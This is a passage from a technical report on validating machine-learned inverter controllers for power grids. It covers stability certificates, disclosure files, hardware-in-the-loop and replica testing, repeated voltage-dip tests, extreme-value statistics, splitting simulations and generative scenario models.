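at every frequency, the ripple shrinks each time it goes round the loop, and oscillations die away. In a three-phase system, Z and Y are small matrices, and the test uses their largest gains. The result is a stability certificate, a proof of stability based only on measured inputs and outputs. It errs on the side of caution, because some combinations that fail the test are stable.

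The certificate holds only for small ripples around the voltage at which the modeller made the scan. For the policy 2d − 20d³, a slow ripple measures the slope of the curve, which is 2 − 60d². At normal voltage the slope is 2, the same as the droop rule's, so a scan there gives the same result for both. At 90% of normal voltage the policy's slope is 1.4, which is 30% lower than the droop rule's, even though the two outputs differ by only 2% of the plant's rating. A scan at the edge of the training range is therefore well worth doing.

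At 60% of normal voltage the slope is −7.6. Suppose that, on the same scale, the grid's voltage changes by 0.2 for each unit of reactive power. The loop gain is then 0.4 at normal voltage and about 1.5 at 60%. The feedback also works in the wrong direction at 60%, so if the voltage fell further, the controller would push it lower still until the controller reached a limit. The certificate from the first scan would be correct but would not apply to this state.

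A working plant is hard to scan at 60% voltage, because measuring a 1 hertz ripple takes at least a second and protection often clears a fault in about a tenth of a second. In a simulation, the modeller can hold the voltage at 60% for as long as necessary, provided the vendor lets users switch off the model's protection.

Gray-box identification starts from a known structure and uses measurements to estimate the unknown numbers in it. Suppose a modeller assumes that the plant injects k times the voltage drop, and fits k to recordings of the learned policy between 90% and 100% of normal voltage. With evenly spread data, the best fit is k = 1.88, which matches the policy to within 1% of the plant's rating. But at 60% of normal voltage, the fitted model injects 75% of the rating while the real policy absorbs 48%. The method is safer for conventional controllers because engineers usually know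 their general structure, whereas the structure of a learned policy is unknown.

To certify the response to large disturbances, the modeller needs a guarantee about the policy's output between tested points. Suppose the vendor can prove that the output never changes by more than 8 times the change in voltage. Testing the policy at every 1% of voltage from 60% to 100% would then fix its output to within 0.04 of the rating everywhere in between. If the tests stopped at 90%, the output at 60% could differ from the last tested value by up to 2.4 times the rating, so the guarantee would rule out nothing the inverter can physically do. Forty-one tests are easy to run, but covering twenty inputs this way would take far too many. A vendor can calculate an upper limit on the output's rate of change from the network's weights, but for large networks this limit is often too high to be useful.

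NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025) takes a similar view of conventional plants. It explains that a large disturbance can trigger limits, mode switches and protection that vary between manufacturers, so nobody can confidently extrapolate from small tests. Large staged tests on a working plant are not feasible, and a suitable fault may never occur. NERC's alternative is to check the planner's simpler model against the EMT model, and the EMT model against factory or laboratory tests of a single inverter. This is sensible, but it makes the validation of both models depend on the inverter tests.

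### A disclosure file for a learned controller

None of these rules gives planners a complete description of a learned controller. A suitable file for the forty plants would include at least:

- the exact version of the policy and the software around it, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the date each plant installed it
- the measurements the policy receives, with their filters, delays and limits, and how far back its memory reaches
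- the conditions in the training, how often they occurred together, and the simulator that produced them
- the conditions in the tests, including sequences of dips, and the worst response in each
- the triggers for any hand-written fallback, how quickly it takes over, and when it hands back control
- every protective function outside the policy that can cut output or disconnect the plant
- the changes that require retesting, and the latest results

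The fallback triggers may be the most valuable thing for vendors to disclose. If a droop rule takes over whenever voltage falls below 90% of normal, the planner can calculate the response to a 60% dip without knowing what the policy would have done. This works only if the fallback acts fast enough. Protection cleared the South Australian faults within 120 milliseconds, so a monitor that averaged voltage over a much longer period might not react in time. The planner also needs to know when the policy resumes control, because forty plants switching back and forth at the same threshold could cause an oscillation.

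Planners can use the length of the policy's memory to decide which sequences to simulate. A policy that retains nothing for more than half a second cannot count dips ten seconds apart. The file should also allow "unknown" as an answer, or vendors may guess. NERC's draft standard set a precedent by letting owners explain in writing which parameters they could not verify.

The vendor should test the policy again after every retraining, even if the intended change is small. Suppose retraining changes the policy from 2d − 10d³ to 2d − 20d³, where d is the voltage drop as a fraction of normal voltage. At 90% of normal voltage, the output falls only from 0.19 to 0.18 of the plant's rating. At 60%, the old policy injected 0.16, but the new one absorbs 0.48. The vendor should run both versions through the same scenarios, including deep and repeated dips, and report the largest differences before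 any plant installs the update. The planner should also keep some scenarios secret so that the vendor cannot train the policy to pass them.

### Vendors' objections

Vendors have good reason to protect a policy that was expensive to train, but the planner seldom needs the source code or weights. Most of the file describes how the controller behaves and where the vendor tested it. Encrypted code and a confidentiality agreement give the model itself reasonable protection, and under the Australian rule, a grid operator can share models without passing on readable code. Copying by repeated queries is harder to prevent. A vendor worried about this could run the planner's scenarios on its own computers, but the planner would then have to trust that the vendor used the right version.

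The security objection is stronger. A record of the voltages at which forty plants disconnect would help an attacker, and with so few manufacturers, one leak could expose much of the fleet. That is a good reason to restrict access to the file and log each use, but not to withhold it from the planner, who cannot protect the grid against a weakness that only the vendor knows about.

Disclosure also takes time and skilled staff. In the NERC workshop slides, Siemens Gamesa says its support backlog exceeds six months, and Vestas argues that no model will ever be perfect and that rules should encourage updates instead of punishing them. This concern is reasonable, because a vendor facing months of paperwork might delay an urgent security fix. Automated tests could cover most routine updates within days, leaving full studies for versions whose responses differ noticeably from the previous version's.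 A signed assurance from the manufacturer would be quicker still, but Vestas calls this insufficient without supporting data.

Disclosure rules are hardest to apply to old plants. MOD-026-2 excuses an owner from supplying an EMT model if the plant began operating before the standard took effect and the manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six US grid operators, including those in Texas and New England, objected that this would shift the burden to planners, who know less about the plants, and would weaken manufacturers' incentive to maintain models. NERC replied that owners could build their own models only through costly tests that might endanger the grid, and that planners could use generic EMT models instead. FERC sided with NERC but requires owners to document that support has ended.

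NERC's reply is reasonable for a conventional plant whose manufacturer has closed. But a generic model would be a poor substitute for a learned policy, because data from similar plants might not show how the policy responds to a deep dip. The vendor of the forty plants could avoid the problem by placing the source code, the weights and the tools needed to compile them in escrow before the first plant enters service.

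## What can hardware-in-the-loop testing show?

The planner can test the product itself instead of relying on a vendor's model. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a real controller or device to a simulated grid that runs in real time. The real controller would still have its dip counter even if the vendor had left it out of the model.

### How the loop works

Suppose the vendor of the forty plants lends the planner one inverter controller. A computer simulates the inverter it would normally control, along with the region's lines, loads and other plants. The test then repeats five steps, thousands of times a second:

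1. The simulator calculates the voltages and currents at the plant for the next instant.
2. Converters turn those numbers into electrical signals on real wires.
3. The controller measures the signals, as it would at the plant, and runs its policy.
4. The controller sends out its response, usually as pulses that tell the inverter's transistors when to switch.
5. The simulator reads the pulses and uses them to calculate the next instant.

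The simulator has to finish each calculation before the next one is due. Vernay, Drouet D'Aubigny and colleagues describe a test setup for a link between France and England in *New HVDC LCC replica platform to improve the study and maintenance* (2017). The setup works in steps of 50 microseconds, and the slowest part of the calculation took less than 30 microseconds. Inverters that switch quickly need shorter steps. The simulator in *Consideration of Control-Loop Interaction in Transient Stability of Grid-Following Inverters* (2026) can work in steps of 200 nanoseconds.

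That 2026 study used a real control processor connected to a simulated 1-megavolt-ampere inverter, a setup called controller hardware-in-the-loop testing. Only weak signals pass between the simulator and the controller, so a simulated fault cannot damage anything. The tests included a voltage sag, a change in input power and a sudden jump in the phase of the voltage wave, like the one that made Californian inverters misread the frequency in 2016.

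In power hardware-in-the-loop testing, the inverter is real too. An amplifier turns the simulated voltage into a full-strength supply, and sensors send the inverter's measured current back to the simulator. *OptiQU* (2026), a project on voltage control, uses this setup with solar inverters, batteries and car chargers, and tests every control method in the laboratory before using it on a real network. These tests include the inverter's own protection and the physical limits of its electronics. Because the amplifier has to supply all the power, a laboratory can test one inverter but not a 100-megawatt plant.

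### How the test setup can create or hide an instability

In a common version of the power test, known as the ideal transformer method, the simulator sends out a voltage and receives a current. It always calculates the voltage from a slightly old current. Suppose the simulated grid is a 100-volt source behind a resistance R, and the real device is a resistance D. The voltage at each step is then

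vₖ₊₁ = 100 − (R/D)vₖ

Each pass round the loop multiplies any error by −R/D. If R is 1 ohm and D is 2 ohms, the error halves each time and soon becomes negligible. If D is only 0.8 ohms, the correct voltage is 44.4 volts, but in a test that starts at 50 volts, the voltage goes to 37.5, then 53.1, then 33.6, and the swings keep growing. The real circuit would be stable, since it contains only a source and two resistors.

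The ratio R/D is the loop gain from the frequency scans described earlier. It is highest when the grid is weak compared with the device, which is when the planner most needs the test.

Delay can also hide an instability. A loop delay of half a millisecond shifts a 50 hertz wave by 9 degrees, which does little harm, but it shifts a 1,000 hertz ripple by 180 degrees, or half a cycle. A device that feeds the ripple would then appear to damp it, and vice versa.

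*Real-Time Simulation and Hardware-in-the-Loop Approaches for Integrating Renewable Energy Sources* (2017) warns that power hardware-in-the-loop tests are very sensitive to loop delay and that the amplifier strongly affects both stability and accuracy. *Using Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop Experiments together with Co-simulation for the Holistic Validation* (2017) explains that engineers can compensate for the delay by predicting the signal slightly ahead, advancing its phase or filtering it. But filtering also changes the result. A simple low-pass filter with a 200 hertz cutoff passes 97% of a 50 hertz signal but only 20% of a 1,000 hertz ripple. If the real plant and grid had a loop gain of 1.5 at 1,000 hertz, the gain in the laboratory would be about 0.3, so an oscillation that grew on the grid could die away in the test.

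Eid, Meagher and colleagues note in *Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching* (2025) that variants of the ideal transformer method give up accuracy to gain stability. They designed an interface to behave as much as possible like a direct connection between grid and device. It was at least about as accurate as the usual method, but they tested it on a resistive load, which is much simpler than an inverter with a learned policy.

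If a test shows a suspicious oscillation, the planner can repeat it with a different delay or filter. If the oscillation changes a lot, the laboratory equipment is probably contributing to it. A controller-only test avoids the amplifier, although its converters and signal links still add some delay.

### The replicas that grid operators keep

High-voltage direct-current (HVDC) links carry power over long distances or between separate grids. Each end has a large converter with fast, complicated controls. Several grid operators keep copies of these controls, called replicas, in laboratories. *Hardware in the loop simulations to test SVC* (2015) defines a replica as an exact copy of the control cubicles installed on site.

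The National HVDC Centre in Scotland opened in 2017. According to SSEN Transmission's *World-first technology to unlock full power of HVDC power systems*, the company owns and runs it in partnership with other British grid companies. The centre's replica control systems include those of the Caithness–Moray link in northern Scotland. Slides from the National HVDC Centre (2025) show that the simulator sends voltages and currents to the replica as analogue signals and receives firing pulses for the converter as digital ones. Engineers used this setup to test how the converter at Spittal, in Caithness, responds to faults on nearby lines and operates on an extremely weak grid.

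SSEN's *MTTE Future Business Model* (2020) describes how the Centre helped bring the link into service in 2018. Staff ran the planned site tests on the replica first, so that engineers knew what results to expect, and then reviewed the real results every day. It also argues that the models grid companies used at the time were not accurate enough to detect harmful interactions between controls. SSEN had an interest in saying this because it was making a case for the Centre's funding.

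Better evidence comes from the power link between France and England, where RTE, the French grid operator, runs the French end. A few months after the link's controls were replaced in 2011–12, a wrong current measurement led to serious equipment damage that put half the link out of service for several weeks. According to Vernay and colleagues, the manufacturer's detailed offline model could not reproduce the incident, even with the manufacturer's help, but a physical replica of the controls at the manufacturer's factory did.

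The offline model failed because the real control software differed from it in many ways. RTE's contract had clearly specified the model, but the manufacturer could not practically update it. Software versions were hard to track, the model needed a particular operating system, and its original developers had left the company. RTE then bought its own replica, which exchanges more than 400 signals with the simulator and runs the same code as the site. RTE's engineers now use replicas to check each software update before installing it. The same procedure would suit a learned policy that the vendor keeps retraining.

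Even a replica usually leaves something out. RTE bought controls for only one of the two parallel circuits, and omitted a cubicle that connects directly to the converter's power switches. When engineers replayed a cable fault from late 2016, the replica matched the recorded voltages and currents well but shut the converter down about 30 milliseconds too early. In a cascade, that difference could change which relay acts first. Vernay and colleagues found the early shutdown hard to explain and suspected differences in the communication equipment.

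To make up for the missing circuit, Vernay and colleagues considered using the replica's output to drive both circuits, but warned that this could cause instability and would be valid only if both experienced the same event. Similarly, if the planner copied one controller's output to all forty plants, the test would be valid only if every plant measured the same voltage.

Replicas can also show that an operating limit is too strict. The utility Hydro-Québec used to reduce the power on its Châteauguay link to New York by 200 megawatts whenever one of two voltage-support devices was out of service. In *Châteauguay Interconnection SVC Refurbishment* (2019), Le-Huy, Abdellaoui and colleagues tested this limit by connecting replicas of the link and one of the support devices to the same simulated grid and simulating the other device in software.

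Their tests varied the type of fault, its location, the point in the voltage wave when it occurred, the number of nearby generators running and which support device was in service. Testing every combination would take 512 runs. With at least nine generators running, the link nearly always recovered well, so they concluded that the 200-megawatt limit was no longer needed. An earlier software model had been too pessimistic because it simplified one control function.

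Replicas of different vendors' equipment are becoming easier to combine. *Testing models and physical cp replicas prior to interaction studies* (2026) reports that seven vendors in the European project InterOPERA supplied models and replicas, which RTE and the Dutch university TU Delft tested on several simulators. Regulators could ask makers of learned controllers for similar models and replicas. The hardware would probably be much smaller than HVDC cubicles.

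### Laboratory tests of learned components

A test on a real-time simulator doesn't always include real equipment. *SafePowerGraph-HIL* (Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2025) tested a neural network that estimates voltages and power flows on a grid but doesn't control it. A real-time simulator ran a nine-bus grid and sent its measurements through a control-room data system to a cloud database. The test included no physical grid device. The simulated loads changed every two and a half minutes, so the 500 load cases took about 21 hours.

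The network had learned from data generated by PandaPower, an ordinary power-flow program. Its normalised squared error for bus voltages and angles was 0.00062 on PandaPower data and 2.06 on data from the real-time simulator, more than 3,000 times higher. Further training on the real-time data reduced the error only to 1.79. For the power supplied by the generator that balances the grid, the error rose less, from 0.00029 to 0.043, and further training reduced it to 0.011.

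Both sets of data came from simulators, although Ma and colleagues describe this as a gap between simulation and reality. The result shows that a network can do well on one simulator and badly on another, even with the same small grid and no faults. Part of the reason could be noise, or simply a different convention for measuring angles. Before testing a deep dip, the planner should therefore check that the policy responds to ordinary conditions in the same way in the vendor's simulator and in the planner's own.

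Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*, tested a learned controller on a real inverter. The inverter supplied a small isolated grid, with an adjustable electronic load in place of customers. They trained a large neural network by reinforcement learning in simulation, then trained two smaller ones to imitate it, because the large one would have used about a third of the time available in each control cycle. The table compares how the smaller networks and two conventional controllers responded when the load resistance suddenly dropped from 200 to 50 ohms.

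| Controller | Voltage distortion | Steady-state error | Computing time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard two-gain controller (PI) | 0.77% | 0.19% | 2.8 µs |
| Model predictive controller | 0.83% | 0.54% | 12.1 µs |
| Learned, 2,687 parameters | 0.56% | 0.39% | 1.2 µs |
| Learned, 487 parameters | 0.57% | 0.44% | 1.2 µs |

The learned controllers produced a cleaner voltage wave than the PI controller but settled further from the target voltage. Their speed advantage may come from how the researchers programmed each controller, since a PI controller needs only a few calculations. The learned policy ran on a desktop computer during the experiment, so the experiment did not test the processor that would go into a product.

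The hardware tests were two load steps, one from 200 ohms and one from 100 ohms. Yang and colleagues left one load step out of the smaller networks' training data, so the test went beyond those examples. But it was an ordinary change in load, and an isolated inverter cannot experience a voltage dip from a wider grid. The smaller networks also add a source of error, because they may stop matching the large network in conditions outside their training data. The planner should therefore always test the version that the vendor installs.

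In *Enhancing PI control in microgrids using machine-learning techniques*, Abo-Elkhair, Abu-Elanien and colleagues (2025) give the learned component less freedom. It adjusts the two gains of a PI controller, and firmware keeps them within 30% and 20% of their normal values. They trained it on 500 simulated hours and then connected a real-time simulator to physical 10-kilowatt converters. They report that the hardware runs confirmed their stability analysis, but they give the length of those runs as 100 hours in one place and more than 1,000 in another.

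The paper also describes tests on unseen extreme weather, ageing equipment and cascading failures, but those were simulated. The voltage sags it lists for training were 10% to 30% deep, so a fall to 60% of normal would be outside that range, although the training also included short circuits that may have caused deeper sags.

Limiting the gains makes the controller easier to check. A gain that stays within 30% of a positive value cannot become negative, so it cannot reverse the response as the policy 2d − 20d³ does in a deep dip. Engineers can begin by testing combinations of the two gains' highest and lowest permitted values. They would still have to test rapid changes between those values, because switching gains can cause oscillations even if each setting is stable by itself.

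Other recent tests are further from the planner's problem. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with three other methods on a real home battery, but the task is to save money as prices change each hour. *D- ANN assisted decentralized frequency restoration schemes in Islanded AC microgrids* describes neural-network frequency control on a real-time simulator whose outputs went to an oscilloscope. Such a setup can show that the software runs in real time, but the oscilloscope only displays the signals.

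*PowerZooJax* includes stress cases unlike the training data and runs 10 to 50 test episodes for each of five separately trained controllers, but it is entirely software. None of these studies reports how a learned controller on real hardware responds to a voltage dip deeper than those in its training, or to several dips in a row.

### Ten dips in a row

The planner could run a half-hour test for repeated voltage dips. In each dip, the simulator lowers the voltage to 60% of normal for a tenth of a second. The first run has one dip, the second has two, and so on up to ten in the tenth run, with ten seconds between dips. Engineers wait just over two minutes between runs so that any counter can reset.

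A controller with a limit of two dips in two minutes, as found at five South Australian wind farms, would disconnect at the third dip, and one with a limit of five would disconnect at the sixth. A controller with a limit of ten would pass, because it disconnects only at the eleventh.

The spacing and depth of the dips matter too. One dip every 50 seconds would put no more than three in any two-minute period, so the test would reveal a limit of two but miss a limit of five. Dips to 92% of normal might be too shallow to count toward the limit.

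A learned policy may have no fixed limit. It could inject 80% of the plant's rating in the first dip, 70% in the second and 60% in the third without ever disconnecting. The planner should therefore record the output in every dip, not just whether the controller stayed connected.

Testing the real turbine controls this way before 2016 would probably have exposed the Australian limits, but only if someone had thought to apply several voltage dips within two minutes.

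Engineers can also switch off the function they need to test. The Châteauguay controls lock after three rapid attempts to restore power within 60 seconds. Le-Huy and colleagues disabled this lock in the replica so they could run many cases without interruption. That was reasonable because they knew about the lock and were looking for the repeated attempts that would trigger it. Anyone using the same setup to study a series of faults would need to turn the lock back on.

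### The cost of real time

A physical controller runs at its own speed, so two minutes of grid time take two minutes in the laboratory. Suppose the planner chooses 200 scenarios and wants to run each at 50 operating points, which are combinations of plant output, temperature and customer demand. If each run lasts 120 seconds, the total is

200 × 50 × 120 = 1,200,000 seconds

or about 14 days without a break. Thirty seconds to reset the equipment between runs would add three and a half days. Repeating everything at five levels of grid strength would take almost ten weeks, before any resets.

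Retraining adds to the testing time. If the vendor released a new policy every three months, repeating the original 14-day programme for each one would occupy a set of equipment about 15% of the time. A second set would halve the wait, but the planner would need another controller and simulator. Without hardware in the loop, engineers can run the same cases on many computers at once, and simulations of small grids may run faster than real time.

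Preparing the equipment also takes time, although a laboratory can share it between projects. Hydro-Québec adapted an older replica for Châteauguay by adding a second rack of connections. Untrained staff can switch between the two projects in under half an hour by swapping a few memory cards, a hard drive and seven cables. Coordinating vendors is much slower, and the National HVDC Centre estimates that extending an HVDC link with a second vendor's converter takes up to 12 months longer than with the original vendor's, mainly because of the extra testing.

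The planner can save time by using the software model to search for dangerous cases and the hardware to check them. The hardware tests should also include some cases that looked safe in software, since a function missing from the model could make a dangerous case look safe. Choosing these cases at random lets the planner use the rule of three to bound the failure rate among all the cases that looked safe. A bound of 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 runs without a failure, which would take just over four days at two minutes each.

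### A real controller on a simulated grid

A hardware-in-the-loop test shows how the real device responds to the simulated grid. If the simulation is wrong, the device may be tested on a voltage that would not occur on the real grid. Suppose that after the heatwave fault, real air conditioners stall and hold the voltage at 70% of normal for three seconds, but the simulated loads let it recover at once. If the plant's protection disconnects the plant after two seconds below 75%, the plant will pass the test but disconnect from the real grid.

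In RTE's replay of the 2016 cable fault, the simulated voltage depended on the model of the undersea cable. Vernay and colleagues ran the replay with two cable models and the same controls. The more detailed model, which accounts for how the cable carries different frequencies, matched the recorded voltage satisfactorily. The simpler one gave a different voltage.

The planner can vary the simulated grid to see whether the result changes. Le-Huy and colleagues deliberately assumed a weak grid, with a short-circuit level (a measure of grid strength) of 4,200 megawatts instead of the typical 6,000, so their decision to lift the 200-megawatt limit did not depend on the grid being at its usual strength. For the heatwave fault, the planner could repeat the test with different assumptions about air conditioners and motors.

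In an open-loop test, engineers apply a fixed voltage pattern to the device and record its response, without simulating the grid. They could hold the voltage at 60% or replay a recording from Spain. The test cannot show how the device's response would change the voltage, but its result remains valid if someone later corrects the load model. The planner can also run the vendor's black-box model on the same pattern. Any difference between the two responses must come from the model or the test equipment, not from a simulated grid.

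## How can extreme scenarios be built when none have been recorded?

Someone has to choose the scenario for every simulation or laboratory test of the forty plants. The ten-dip test uses a simple scenario of ten dips with a fixed depth, length and spacing, a pattern the region has never recorded. A full synthetic scenario for the heatwave fault would also need to specify the temperature, the level of demand, which plants are out for repair and the sequence of equipment failures.

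Engineers can write an extreme scenario by hand, extrapolate it from milder events, steer a simulator towards failure, or use a generative model, which learns from examples to produce new ones. With any of these methods, they must ask whether the scenario is physically possible, how likely it is, and whether the simulator remains accurate in it. Each question needs its own evidence. For example, voltage can dip to 60% of normal during a record heatwave, but nobody knows how often to expect this, and simulated air conditioners may behave very differently from real ones at that voltage.

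### Engineering stress cases

The oldest approach is to specify a severe event and simulate it. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* contains a table of extreme events, including the loss of a whole substation, a large gas pipeline or every unit at a power station. Planners select the events they expect to do the most damage to their part of the grid and record their reasons.

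One entry in the table covers nuclear plants that shut down for a day or more because similar designs share a fault. The forty plants pose a very similar problem because they share a policy, so the planner could add an event in which all forty respond wrongly to the same dip. The table also allows for other events "based upon operating experience", but three quiet years with the learned controllers provide very little of that. In South Australia, AEMO had no experience of dip counters before September 2016.

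Engineers can build a stress case without estimating its probability, and others can check its conditions against physics. But it is easy to combine conditions that do not occur together, such as solar output at its midday peak and demand at its evening peak. The opposite mistake is to treat related conditions as independent. Three conditions that each occur on 1 day in 100 would coincide on 1 day in a million if they were independent. But a heatwave can cause all three, so the true figure could be anywhere up to 1 day in 100.

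NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* takes its extreme weather from historical records, so the conditions are known to be possible. Planners must use at least 40 years of temperature data and choose one of the 20 most extreme conditions, measured by a three-day average. According to FERC, NERC based its own set of benchmark events on 43 years of weather data, and planners must repeat the study at least every five years. The standard never requires planners to study a heatwave worse than any on record, and it lets them choose the twentieth worst.

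The standard does cover a line fault in that heat. If the main simulation shows that losing one high-voltage line would start a cascade, the planner has to prepare a corrective plan. If a cascade would start only after two lines on the same towers fail, the planner only has to evaluate and document possible actions.

### Extrapolating from milder events

To study heat beyond the record, statisticians extrapolate from the hottest days that did occur. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review a common approach that uses only observations above a high threshold, u. For a wide range of quantities, the chance that an observation Y above u also exceeds a higher value x is approximately

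P(Y > x | Y > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

If Y exceeds the threshold λ times a year on average, it should exceed x about λT times this probability in T years. Setting that number to 1 and solving for x gives the return level:

x = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1]

The symbols mean:

- x, the return level, which Y exceeds once in T years on average
- u, the threshold
- σ, the scale, which sets the typical size of an exceedance
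- ξ, the shape, which sets how quickly larger exceedances become rarer
- λ, the average number of exceedances a year
- T, the return period in years

As ξ tends to 0, the formula becomes x = u + σ ln(λT). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, so very large values are more common. A negative ξ implies an upper limit on Y.

Suppose a planner's index of grid heat stress exceeds 100 about once a year, with a scale parameter of σ = 10. The 1,000-year level then depends heavily on the shape parameter.

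| Shape ξ | Calculation | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100 + 50(1 − 1,000^−0.2) | about 137 |
| tends to 0 | 100 + 10 ln 1,000 | about 169 |
| 0.2 | 100 + 50(1,000^0.2 − 1) | about 249 |

A short record cannot show which row is right. Belzile and Davison's large-sample result implies a standard error for ξ of about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of exceedances. They suggest using at least 20 or so exceedances, which is the number that twenty years of this index would supply. The standard error would then be about 0.22, so shapes of 0 and 0.2 are less than one standard error apart. If the best estimate were 0, a rough 95% interval would run from −0.44 to 0.44. With σ fixed at 10, the 1,000-year level could be anywhere from about 122 to 550.

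Halving the standard error to about 0.1 takes 100 exceedances, or a century of data. The planner could lower the threshold to collect more exceedances, but milder days may be a poor guide to extreme ones.

The shape parameter, ξ, is also hard to estimate in other fields. In *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026), the median standard error of ξ was about 4.7 and 7 times those of the model's other two parameters. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) reports trimmed averages from its simulations because a few high estimates of ξ produced unrealistic return levels.

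Prior information from other sites can make estimates of extremes much more precise. In *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022), a prior for the shape parameter narrowed the confidence interval for the 10,000-year sea level by 2.5 metres. The narrower interval is reliable only to the extent that the site's extremes resemble those at the sites that supplied the prior.

Upper limits fitted to past weather records can fail badly. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) reports that during the heatwave of June 2021, temperatures across much of the US Pacific Northwest exceeded the limits fitted to earlier records from single weather stations, even after allowing for climate change. The fitted models had given these temperatures a probability of zero.

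Zhang and colleagues then fitted a single model to data up to 2020 from 438 stations. Its central estimates of the upper limits exceeded the 2021 peak at more than 96% of the stations. This is a large improvement, but they designed the model after the heatwave and knew what it had to accommodate.

Weather forecasters did better, predicting the record temperatures several days ahead. Their models calculate atmospheric physics, so they can produce temperatures higher than any station has measured. Planners can take extreme weather scenarios from such models too. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes sets of 1,000 simulations that start from an extreme final state, with the 2021 heatwave as a test case. A method like this could supply many versions of the days before a heatwave. Those days matter to a grid because buildings and transformers heat up over several days.

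Even with a perfect estimate of the 1,000-year temperature, the planner would not know how the controllers would respond to it. As the policy 2d − 20d³ showed, the planner cannot extrapolate that response from ordinary dips.

### Steering a simulator towards failure

If the planner has a simulator with random faults and outages, simply running it many times will eventually produce a cascade. Splitting produces one much sooner by saving the runs that get closest to failure and continuing from there. Suppose the planner defines four levels, from a first plant disconnecting to the whole region losing power, and a run at any level has a 0.1 chance of reaching the next. The probability of a cascade is then

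0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Splitting estimates it as follows:

1. Start 1,000 runs from normal conditions. About 100 reach the first level.
2. Save the complete state of each of those runs at the moment it gets there.
3. Start 1,000 new runs from copies of the saved states, with fresh random events. About 100 reach the second level.
4. Repeat for the remaining levels, then multiply the four observed fractions.

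This takes 4,000 runs, most of them shorter than a full run. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) gives an approximate formula for the squared relative error. Each level adds (1 − p)/(pM), where p is the chance of reaching that level from the one before and M is the number of runs at that level. Here the total is 4 × 0.9/100 = 0.036, so the standard error is about 19% of the estimate. With 4,000 ordinary runs, it would be about 158%, and two times in three the planner would see no cascade.

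López and Azarbahram tested splitting on a simulated wireless network, counting a run as a failure if data delays stayed above 100 milliseconds for five seconds. Each run's progress score rose with the delay until it reached 100 milliseconds, then with how long it stayed above that level. With the same amount of computing as splitting, ordinary simulation completed 4,167 one-minute runs, too few to estimate a probability below about 2.4 in 10,000. They calculate that splitting could register probabilities as small as about 1 in 100 million, though an estimate that small would not necessarily be accurate.

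Researchers have also used splitting on power systems. *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) looks for generation shortfalls by starting with an unrealistically high demand and lowering it in steps to the real level. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) cautions that splitting needs careful tuning and each stage may still need a huge number of runs. A related approach searches for the most probable path to a rare failure. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) calls this path an instanton. A planner could use it to decide which weakness to fix first.

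The progress score largely determines which failures splitting can find. If the planner scored each run by how far voltage had fallen, the method would discard runs resembling the Iberian blackout, in which voltage rose. A dip counter is harder to account for because a wind farm with a limit of two still operates normally after its second dip, so the score does not reflect that one more dip would shut it down. The planner could add the number of recent dips to the score, but only after suspecting that it matters. If no run reaches the next level, López and Azarbahram's procedure returns an estimate of zero, which does not prove that a cascade is impossible.

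Splitting also requires a simulator that can stop, save its full state and restart from it. For the forty plants, that state includes the controllers' memory. If a black-box model restarted with its dip counter at zero, each split would erase the history that was about to cause the failure. Copying the internal state of a physical controller hundreds of times is impractical, so splitting should be done in software.

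The final probability depends on the failure rates and equipment models in the simulator. If the true chance of passing each of the four levels were twice the simulated chance, the true risk would be 16 times the estimate (2⁴). As with the rule of three, more runs would not correct this error.

### Learned models that generate scenarios

A model trained in the usual way learns to match its examples, so it has no reason to produce extremes if the examples contain none. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, propose a method that adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

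error on the examples + w × W₁(model's distribution, assumed distribution)

Both distributions describe a single number measuring how extreme an event is, such as the heaviest rainfall anywhere on a map. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. The weight w sets the balance between the two terms. If the assumed distribution includes rainfall above 200 millimetres and the model never produces more than 150, W₁ stays high until training changes the model.

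The user has to supply the assumed distribution, including its tail. Chang and Sapsis suggest deriving it from theory or from a larger dataset that lacks the labels needed for ordinary training. If neither is available, the user can assume one, such as an extreme-value distribution. The planner would then be as uncertain about ξ as before, and the model would generate scenarios to match whichever value the planner picked.

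Chang and Sapsis first tried the method on an artificial surface with a peak that none of the 100 training points lay near. The trained model produced about the right distribution of heights but did not reliably find the peak. Across 20 networks trained in the same way, the standard deviation of the predicted peak's location was 4.0, while the true peak was 2.9 from the centre.

They then used 25 years of US rainfall data to test whether a model could turn coarse rainfall maps into detailed ones. The model trained on detailed maps from only half a year. With ordinary training it missed the most extreme rainfall, but with η-learning it closely matched the 25-year distribution of daily peaks. Some of the storms it generated were in the wrong place, though, and one example had extreme rainfall on a day when none fell. The average error over whole maps rose by about 8%.

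In this test and most of the others, Chang and Sapsis used the true distribution as the assumed one. The results therefore show that the model can reproduce a tail it was given, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one. In a further test they assumed a heavier tail, and the generated rainfall became heavier to match. They state that this does not show such rainfall will occur, and that any error in the assumed tail carries over into the results.

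The planner could reasonably use η-learning to turn coarse climate projections into detailed heat maps, repeating this with several assumed tails. But η-learning would be a poor way to predict the controllers' responses, because a model given ordinary responses and an assumed share of failures might place the failures at almost any voltage.

A generated scenario can also break the rules of the system it is supposed to describe. *Learning and Structurally Validating Simulation Scenario Continuations in Dynamic Graph Systems* (Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo, 2026) measures how often this happens with a generative model trained on simulated networks, whose nodes represented things like power supply, communications and repair capacity. The researchers checked the model's scenarios against explicit rules they had withheld from it, such as limits on how well a service can run when its inputs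 are failing.

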